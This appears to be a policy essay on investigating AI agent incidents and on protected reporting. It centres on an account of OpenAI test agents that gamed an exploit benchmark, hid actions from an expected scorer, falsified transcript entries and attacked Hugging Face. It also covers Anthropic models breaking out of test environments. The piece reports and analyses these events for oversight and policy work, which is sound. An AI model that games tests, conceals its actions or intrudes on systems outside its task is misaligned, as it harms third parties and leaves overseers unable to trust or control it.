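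One event can lead to several kinds of investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs and contacted the FBI. OpenAI examined its agents' transcripts, and three outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour. Another project was closer to an audit. According to METR's list of its publications, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reported in October on three weeks spent looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

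### Three kinds of cause

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. An investigator who catches an agent in a harmful act therefore needs a list of possible causes to test.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose the bicycle shops ask their agent for 40 inner tubes and it orders 400.

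- System factors lie in how the developer built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and the program around the model. The developer may have rewarded the agent for finishing orders quickly and never for checking quantities.
- Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information available. The supplier's page may have sold tubes in boxes of ten and mentioned this only in small print.
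- Cognitive errors are mistakes that show in the agent's own output. The agent may have read "box of 10" and still ordered 40 boxes.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident, and the other two kinds of cause make them more likely. Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors by the step that failed. The agent might never have noticed the box size (observation), noticed it but not understood that it changed the quantity (understanding), realised that 400 tubes would arrive and ordered them anyway (decision-making), or planned to order four boxes and filled in the form wrongly (action execution). These labels describe what the agent did, without implying that it thinks as a person does. They are useful because the right repair depends on which step failed. A clearer product page would help with the first two errors but would not stop an agent from knowingly over-ordering.

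The framework draws on methods from aviation and other hazardous industries. One method, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, also has separate levels for poor supervision and the organisation's habits. The three categories for AI agents have no obvious place for a manager's decision to carry on after a warning, and the Hugging Face case included a decision an investigator would want to examine.

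### What the two companies worked out

The main public account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Together with the companies' own statements, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | an agent gains administrator's access to a store of software packages inside OpenAI |
| 4–7 July | agents' heavy use of the store causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests, replaces the store and approves a restart |
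| 8 July | agents in a new round of tests start a shared message board in the new store |
| 11–13 July | agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside inquiry |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

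The roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered took place over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Estimates of the duration differ because they count from different points. The Decoder dates the start of the incident to 9 July, when the models began breaking out of their test environment, which makes the duration about four days. METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July, which fits the figure of two and a half days.

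Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruders were doing to its systems, but not whose agents they were or why they had broken in. OpenAI could have learned both from its transcripts, but did not connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. The two sets of records agree where they overlap. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access at that time.

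OpenAI had a warning before 8 July. By the time it restarted the tests, it knew that agents had gained administrator's access to the store, and it had worked on the flaw that let them in. Several of its researchers told METR's team that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Replacing the store erased the messages that agents had left in the old one. The outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so they could say little about how the behaviour had developed.

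### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, METR published a proposal on how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. Companies should log every serious case of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's summary. Outsiders would lead these investigations or closely review them. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. They might also ask for versions of a model trained without certain data, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower inquiries to supply basic facts sooner.

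A day later, OpenAI accepted an inquiry of the narrower kind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a METR contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but spent six there after two further invitations. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

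The two sides agreed on seven questions, the last of them at OpenAI's request.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | to attack a test program through one specified flaw and no other |
| What happened, in order? | a message board, then joint projects to cheat on the test, then the attack |
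| How did the agents reason? | some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway |
| Did they conceal their actions? | yes, mainly from the software they expected to mark their work |
| Did they collaborate? | yes, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the test itself contribute? | yes, because many of its tasks were impossible |

The evidence consisted of 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the entries were fragments of files. After piecing these together, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files.

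The researchers also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could miss agents whose part in it looked different. On their second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

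For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers drew a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent in the set, but could not trace the last one. METR concluded that these agents had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 per cent of the activity because some had gaps. One failure in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true figure as low as about 95 per cent, but not with one near the earlier 30 per cent.

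The fuller set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The researchers discovered only on the third visit that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. If they had published after the two days originally planned, readers would not have known that some records were unreliable.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks searched widely for other ways to pass, and some found the message board.

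The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer that they expected to check their transcripts. Early reports assumed that they had broken in to steal the answers, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the board, two days before the attack. They had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have passed just by handing in the flag.

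This correction affects the repair, because better protection for the answers might have been enough if the agents had been after them. On METR's account, OpenAI would do more good by removing the impossible tasks and separating the agents from one another, but it would still have to deal with agents that knowingly went beyond their instructions.

METR is right to say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" in this way, because its conclusion rests on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and messages. Anthropic tested its models' stated reasons by rerunning the models with altered evidence. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but here it also prevented the most informative experiment. A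 company could instead keep such a model in a sealed environment where investigators can run it under supervision.

### The limits of the evidence

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for the actions in between. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to recover the missing times. The researchers estimated them from clock times that an agent had happened to see, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 14:00 and later 14:10, with nine steps in between, they placed the fifth step at 14:05.

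To test the method, they hid known times and used it to estimate them. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The trials came disproportionately from stretches of a run with many clock readings, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew over a day, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first.

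The transcripts contained too much text for anyone to read in full, and many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 36 years of full-time work. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

These analysing agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one analysing agent did not make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face about a malicious submission. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem,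 because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysing agents, though it noticed no specific case. The same model produced the figure of about 700 attackers by going through every transcript for agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped to. A company could reduce the risk of deception by letting investigators check a sample with a different developer's model, provided this didn't reveal the company's secrets to a competitor.

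The message board was also an imperfect record, because agents had obtained administrator's rights over the machines that ran it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and considers it unlikely that anyone had seriously altered the copy. A tamper-evident log would have allowed METR to check.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out a further week in which agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. METR's team could not examine whether agents had attacked anyone besides Hugging Face, although OpenAI reported that the incident had exposed login details on four other platforms. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how strong the safeguards were, and how OpenAI investigated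 the problem and planned to fix it.

As a result, the report explains some kinds of cause much better than others. It covers context well: the impossible tasks, the shared store, and tens of thousands of agents running at once, some of them for days. It also documents errors of understanding, such as the belief in a scorer that did not exist, and agents' decisions to join an attack they recognised as out of bounds. It explains little about system factors. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many took on work that other agents assigned to them. The team was not allowed to follow this up, and it could not ask who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew.

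OpenAI's own report appeared on the same day and drew partly on the outside inquiry. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims.

### Early access and its price

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI gave outsiders access nine days after it had recognised the agents as its own, while its staff were still working out what had happened. It handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When the researchers showed that the first set covered less than a third of the activity, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a better set, though it could have stopped after the first visit if it had wanted only a favourable verdict.

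Some critics object to the terms of the investigation and blame OpenAI, not the researchers. They say OpenAI imposed very restrictive conditions and then took credit for an independent investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The critics want investigators to have full access and editorial independence, required by law if companies will not offer them.

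METR acknowledges that its team knew a severe report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. This pressure is hard to avoid when investigators can enter only by invitation, because each report influences whether they will be invited again.

The limits on scope weakened the inquiry more than OpenAI's right to redact did. OpenAI has to answer for the attack, but the agreed questions concerned its agents and left out its own decisions. Redaction was a smaller problem. AI companies do have secrets, some of them dangerous to publish, and METR kept the right to describe the terms and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, so it could tell readers about a gap and they could allow for it.

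The report reached a more powerful forum on 30 September, when METR's president, Chris Painter, presented evidence to a Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congressional committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, so they could ask the questions that METR's agreement had excluded.

Terms vary even within one organisation's work. Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic concerned the company's assessment of its own risks, not an incident, but they show the range. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Two weeks later came METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which had much better terms.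 The work behind it took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| Inquiry | Evidence | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August | transcripts, messages and interviews | could redact non-public information; METR could describe the terms and flag important redactions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | one internal report | could redact anything or veto publication, but did neither |
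| METR on Anthropic, November | an internal report and extensive other private data | could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |
| US National Transportation Safety Board | whatever the law lets it demand | none over the findings, though the law restricts the release of trade secrets |

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and major accidents in other forms of transport, without needing to be invited. Its investigators can enter accident scenes, take and test wreckage, inspect a company's records, and issue subpoenas that a court will enforce. Congress first placed the board inside the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

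The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates, because nobody understands an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. It handles this through the party system, inviting the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others with technical knowledge to join the investigation as parties. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, has a right to take part. Parties cannot send lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents claimants. They help to collect and interpret the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

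The parties also give up control over publicity. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation into the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet that January. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering and barred the company from questioning other participants at the public hearing. The NTSB sets the terms on which a manufacturer takes part, whereas METR's team agreed its terms with the company it was investigating.

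By law, nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies less reason to fight over the wording of the probable cause and lets the board write plainly about mistakes. Victims can still use the facts, because courts can admit the investigators' factual reports and lawyers can gather their own evidence. People who speak to investigators need separate protections, which belong in the rules on punishment and reporting. The board cannot fine anyone or order a repair. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any addressed to it.

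RAND Corporation researchers criticized the party system in a study completed in 1999, warning that parties facing large lawsuits have an interest in steering an investigation. They urged the NTSB to draw more on outside experts. An AI board would face a worse version of this problem, because the developer would supply the expertise and possibly also the model used to read the evidence.

Two other differences between AI incidents and crashes would limit an AI board modeled on the NTSB. Breaches by AI agents are easier to miss than crashes, and a board cannot demand evidence about an incident it has not heard of, so it would also need mandatory reporting. Full NTSB investigations tend to take one to two years, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. METR's report came out four weeks after its team arrived, and for a technology that changes this fast, that speed was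 worth some loss of depth. The NTSB publishes a short factual report within about a month and the full analysis later, and an AI board could do the same.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic searched its own test records and announced three intrusions on 30 July. Willison (2026), citing the company's post, noted that they involved six runs, four of which had affected the same organisation. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests while it reviewed the transcripts.

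Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why that search missed the fourth intrusion. To disclose quickly, the company had asked an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked some in which the model also had internet access. The wider search that followed first filtered the 481 million transcripts for simple signs of an internet connection, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million matches for harmful conduct. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

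Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, because a method that missed them would have been worthless. But the search might still miss cases of a different type. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes Anthropic's October report that its models had also tried to get into or interfere with government websites. In one test, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photo had been taken. It found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. In another, it obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee. These cases are milder than the intrusions, so they do not contradict the September result, but a reader who had seen only that result could have thought the search was finished.

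Anthropic was investigating itself, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had looked in the right places, so it signed an agreement with METR. Anthropic said in September that METR would have wide access for eight weeks, with the option of an extension. That is much longer than the six days at OpenAI. As of 23 November, almost 11 weeks after the announcement, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents. METR did publish a review on 5 November, but it came from separate work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The delay may only mean that the inquiry needed its extension, but in the meantime the public has had to rely on Anthropic's account.

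The break-out during the UK AI Security Institute's tests was investigated differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It came out on 23 October, together with a separate report on the institute's website, so readers could compare accounts from two organisations with different interests. The institute does not answer to Anthropic, but it had run the test and deliberately switched on internet access, so it too was examining its own decisions. Neither organisation was as independent of the incident as the NTSB is of a crash it investigates.

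### How many incidents anyone can investigate

Three people working for six days make 18 person-days. If investigators gave the same effort to each of 10,000 incidents, they would need 180,000 person-days, or 800 years of work for one person at 225 working days a year. At $400,000 a case, the computing alone would cost $4 billion. The effort at OpenAI was larger than 18 person-days, since that figure leaves out the time the team spent drafting elsewhere and all the hours OpenAI's staff worked.

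Ten thousand is a reasonable number, given that tens of thousands of cases are reportedly under review. METR listed 44 incidents in its Frontier Risk Report that May, covering agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At this rate, even those 44 would take its three investigators more than a year.

Most incidents are much simpler, however. The false complaint about the brakes involved one agent and one email, and an examiner with a full log might settle it in half a day. Suppose investigators examined 100 of 10,000 cases as thoroughly as the Hugging Face attack and spent half a day on each of the others. The large cases would take 1,800 person-days and the small ones 4,950. That is 30 years of work for one person, or one year for a staff of 30.

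The NTSB divides its work in a similar way. It has around 400 employees and handles more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, many without sending its own staff to the scene. It can do this partly because light aircraft crashes usually resemble others its investigators have seen. AI investigators do not yet have that experience, and a minor case may have the same cause as a serious one. The outage in OpenAI's software store on 4 July would probably have been classed as a half-day case.

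## Punishment and protected reporting

An investigator who has half a day for a case depends heavily on what the people involved are willing to say. The OpenAI staff who dealt with the outage on 4 July could probably have explained in an hour what outsiders would need weeks to reconstruct. But anyone who explains a failure candidly may provide evidence against themselves or their employer.

The argument for protecting such people has three premises and a conclusion:

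1. The people who know about a failure are often the people whom others would punish for it.
2. The more punishment they expect, the less they report.
3. Failures that nobody reports tend to recur.
4. So regulators and employers should protect some reports from punishment.

The premises omit the fact that punishment also deters carelessness. Protection weakens that deterrent, so it is worthwhile only if the extra reports prevent more harm than the extra carelessness causes.

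### Why people keep quiet

A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose may be the only person who knows. In 1995 David Cullen and colleagues used patients' records and staff interviews to look for injuries caused by drugs in an American teaching hospital. They found 54, and staff had filed incident reports on three.

The company that runs an AI agent often holds the only useful record, but outsiders sometimes learn of an incident first. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists users and victims of harm among the people who can report, and they usually have no penalty to fear. Protection from punishment therefore matters most for breaches that no outsider notices.

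Some of the best evidence that fear reduces reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 the Danish parliament made controllers' reports of their own mistakes confidential and exempt from punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs the service, counted 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The comparison had no control group. The new law also made it an offence not to report, and the new system took in more minor events. A fairer measure is the number of reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from 15 to between 40 and 50 a year.

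Staff also fail to report incidents for reasons that a promise not to punish them would do little to address. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86 per cent of the harmful events that doctors had identified in a sample of patients' records. Hospital administrators said staff had not thought most of these events reportable. When Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia in 2006, the most common complaint in both groups was that they never heard what came of their reports.

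A 1974 air crash shows how unreported failures recur. A TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at TWA.

Protected reports prevent failures from recurring only if someone with the power to change things reads them and acts. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other near that airport. The data had been available before the collision. OpenAI also had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

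### Just culture

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason proposed a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes safely but know that some conduct will still be punished. He rejected promising never to punish anyone as a way to get more reports, because a few unsafe acts are outrageous and a workforce that sees them go unpunished loses respect for the system.

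James Reason suggested several questions for deciding which conduct to punish. Did the person intend the act, and did they intend the harm? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was that rule workable? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in the same circumstances? If most colleagues would have, punishing one of them achieves little, because the next person in the job is likely to repeat the mistake.

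In 2001 David Marx adapted the idea for hospitals. His later work sorts conduct into three categories, which also fit the bicycle shops.

| Category | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip | a clerk ticks the wrong box and lets the agent claim refunds | support the clerk and redesign the form |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut whose danger the person does not see, or believes is justified | someone in IT switches off the approval step because it is slow | coach the employee and speed up the step |
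| Recklessness: consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | the employee knows that the agent has invented claims and switches off the step anyway | punish the employee |

The supplier receives the same false complaint in all three cases. The response depends on what the employee knew and chose, because luck partly determines how much harm follows.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how much the category depends on facts an outsider may not have. The person who approved the restart may have believed the repaired store was safe, or may have known that agents were likely to break in again, and METR's team could not ask which was true.

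Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies safety, raises a deeper objection in his book *Just Culture*. Somebody has to decide whether an act was a mistake or an offence, because the act itself does not settle the question, and that person usually has power over the one being judged and a stake in the answer. For example, a manager who calls the IT employee reckless no longer has to explain why the approval step was so slow.

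Dekker replies that organisations should spend less effort defining the line and more deciding, before an incident occurs, who will draw it. He wants people who know the work to take part, and limits on when prosecutors can use safety reports. In later editions he adds a restorative approach, which starts with the questions of who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need.

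His reply only transfers the power to other people, and colleagues can be too lenient with one of their own. That is still better than letting the manager decide alone. An AI company could use a panel with one engineer from another team and one outsider, and require it to write down its reasons.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the 1974 crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report hazards. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* identifies three features that make the system work: reports go to NASA instead of the FAA, NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees them, and the reporter gets proof of filing.

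The proof of filing is a strip with the pilot's name on it, taken from the top of the report form. NASA's analysts may telephone the pilot with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and return it. They keep no copy of the name, but NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and an air traffic controller sees it on radar. The FAA cannot use the pilot's report as evidence, but it can use the radar data to find that the pilot broke the rules. That finding stands. The FAA will nevertheless waive the fine or suspension if the case meets all of these conditions:

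- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total, which shows that pilots, controllers and cabin crew trust the system enough to use it. The volume doesn't measure how safe flying is, because people choose what to report and a rise may only mean that more of them are choosing to report.

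The FAA's waiver of penalties encourages pilots to report violations partly because they expect the FAA to find out anyway. A pilot whose violation would otherwise go undetected gains little from the waiver. A similar scheme for AI would therefore need a way to detect incidents independently of reports, as radar does in aviation, as well as a waiver of penalties.

### The Vaught case

Medicine has no national waiver of this kind, and a death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows what can happen without one. On 26 December 2017 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, had to give 75-year-old Charlene Murphey the sedative Versed before a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet, which listed the drug only under its generic name, midazolam. When she found nothing, she used an override that gave access to many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium,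 which paralyses the muscles. Murphey's heart stopped while she waited for the scan, and she died the next day.

Vaught told colleagues which drug she had given and later admitted several errors to state investigators. Vanderbilt dismissed her. It did not report the error to regulators, though the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. The hospital's settlement with the family barred them from discussing the details. An anonymous tip alerted federal inspectors to the case in 2018, and prosecutors charged Vaught the following year.

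The prosecutors treated the cabinet's record of the override as evidence of recklessness, but for anyone trying to improve the hospital it was evidence of a bad system. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day because of delays after a computer upgrade, and that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days. The prosecutors also pointed to warnings that Vaught had missed. Versed is a liquid, but she had to mix the vecuronium from powder, and the cap of the vial warned that it contained a paralysing agent.

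In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The American Nurses Association said the verdict criminalised "the honest reporting of mistakes", and other professional bodies warned that nurses would hide errors. The prosecutor's office replied that the case was about gross neglect by one nurse and was not an indictment of the profession.

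The prosecutors had a serious argument, because a patient had died and a family may reasonably expect the law to treat a professional's gross neglect like anyone else's. But the trial treated two acts as one, and they differ under Reason's question about colleagues. Most nurses there would have used the override, so her using it is weak evidence against her. Far fewer would probably have injected a drug without reading the label, which is a better reason to blame her. Under Marx's scheme, even that calls for punishment only if she knew of the danger and ignored it, whereas the criminal law can also punish someone who failed to notice it.

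The unequal treatment of the nurse and the hospital sent a worse signal than the conviction alone. A state investigator testified that the hospital bore heavy responsibility for the death, yet prosecutors charged only Vaught. She had admitted her part early, while the hospital had concealed the cause of death.

### Candour and lawsuits at AI companies

An AI company faces a similar choice about whether to be frank. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. The group of people who might use a report this way is growing. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that on 5 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force to organise its enforcement involving advanced AI. The department's memorandum mainly concerns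 misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, but a company's lawyers will notice that it covers both criminal and civil enforcement.

Many companies put investigations under legal privilege. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares for a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts, so a court can still demand the agent's logs. A company that wants to keep its analysis of those logs secret will ask its law firm to hire the investigators.

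Legal privilege may not keep an investigation report confidential. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a large data theft, partly because the bank would have commissioned such a report for business reasons anyway. Most US courts also hold that a company which shows a privileged report to a regulator gives up the privilege against everyone else.

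Privilege can also damage the investigation. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a final report. If lawyers for AI companies do the same, engineers at those companies will know less about their company's failures.

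Safe harbours, which promise lighter penalties for prompt and full reports, could make companies less secretive, and GovAI recommends piloting them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Such a rule could make the report inadmissible in a lawsuit while leaving the logs available to the court, much as US law treats the NTSB's reports.

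Keeping protected reporting separate from other channels would help. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which serve different purposes. A company could file a short compulsory notice, without protection, with the regulator and a detailed protected account with a body that cannot punish it, just as NASA cannot punish pilots.

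US policy has moved quickly from threats towards liability relief. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the White House task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A month later, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for security incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. Accounts differ on who would benefit. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report, the aim was to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* likewise mentions operators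 of critical infrastructure.

Geller's version of the relief would cover Hugging Face, while Bloomberg's could also cover OpenAI. The argument for protection is stronger for the victim, which did not create the danger. But the developer knows more about why the agent attacked, so more information is lost if it stays silent.

### Protection for staff

NASA's aviation safety reporting system protects people who report their own mistakes, and whistleblower laws protect people who report someone else's. An AI company needs both protections, because an engineer who reports a breach, such as an open internet connection, may have caused it herself or found a breach that someone else caused.

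California's SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids developers to retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A salesperson who saw a worrying transcript, or an employee of an outside testing firm such as Irregular, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the 2026 near misses were not clearly illegal.

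In the EU, whistleblowers who report violations of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require the largest US developers to protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so some staff could have less protection than they do now if the federal version is narrow.

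### Why a company is not a frightened pilot

A pilot who loses a licence loses a livelihood, but a large AI company has lawyers, money and time, and can treat a fine as a cost of business. It can also report late, or report only what was about to leak, and then claim immunity for the rest. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) therefore calls for liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket safe harbour.

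Offering a lower fine for reporting a breach will persuade a company that considers only fines if silence would cost it more on average. Suppose a breach carries a fine of $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered if the company stays silent. Silence then costs $1 million on average. If the regulator halves the fine for companies that report, reporting costs $5 million, so the company will say nothing. If the law adds $50 million for concealment, silence costs an average of $6 million (a tenth of $60 million) and reporting becomes cheaper. Raising the chance of discovery to six in ten would also bring the average cost of silence to $6 million, without the extra fine.

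Some existing penalties are so small that waiving them would give companies little reason to report incidents. SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, as Schwarcz and Wolff note in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $100,000, a quarter of the value of the free computing that OpenAI gave METR's team. Lawsuits are a bigger threat to companies, but protecting companies from them takes compensation away from victims.

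Illinois has already seen a proposal of that kind. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies were backing opposing bills in the state in April. The bill OpenAI supported would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this approach a "carrot", since immunity is the reward for openness. But the required documents are written before any harm occurs, and neither condition requires the developer to report the harm afterwards.

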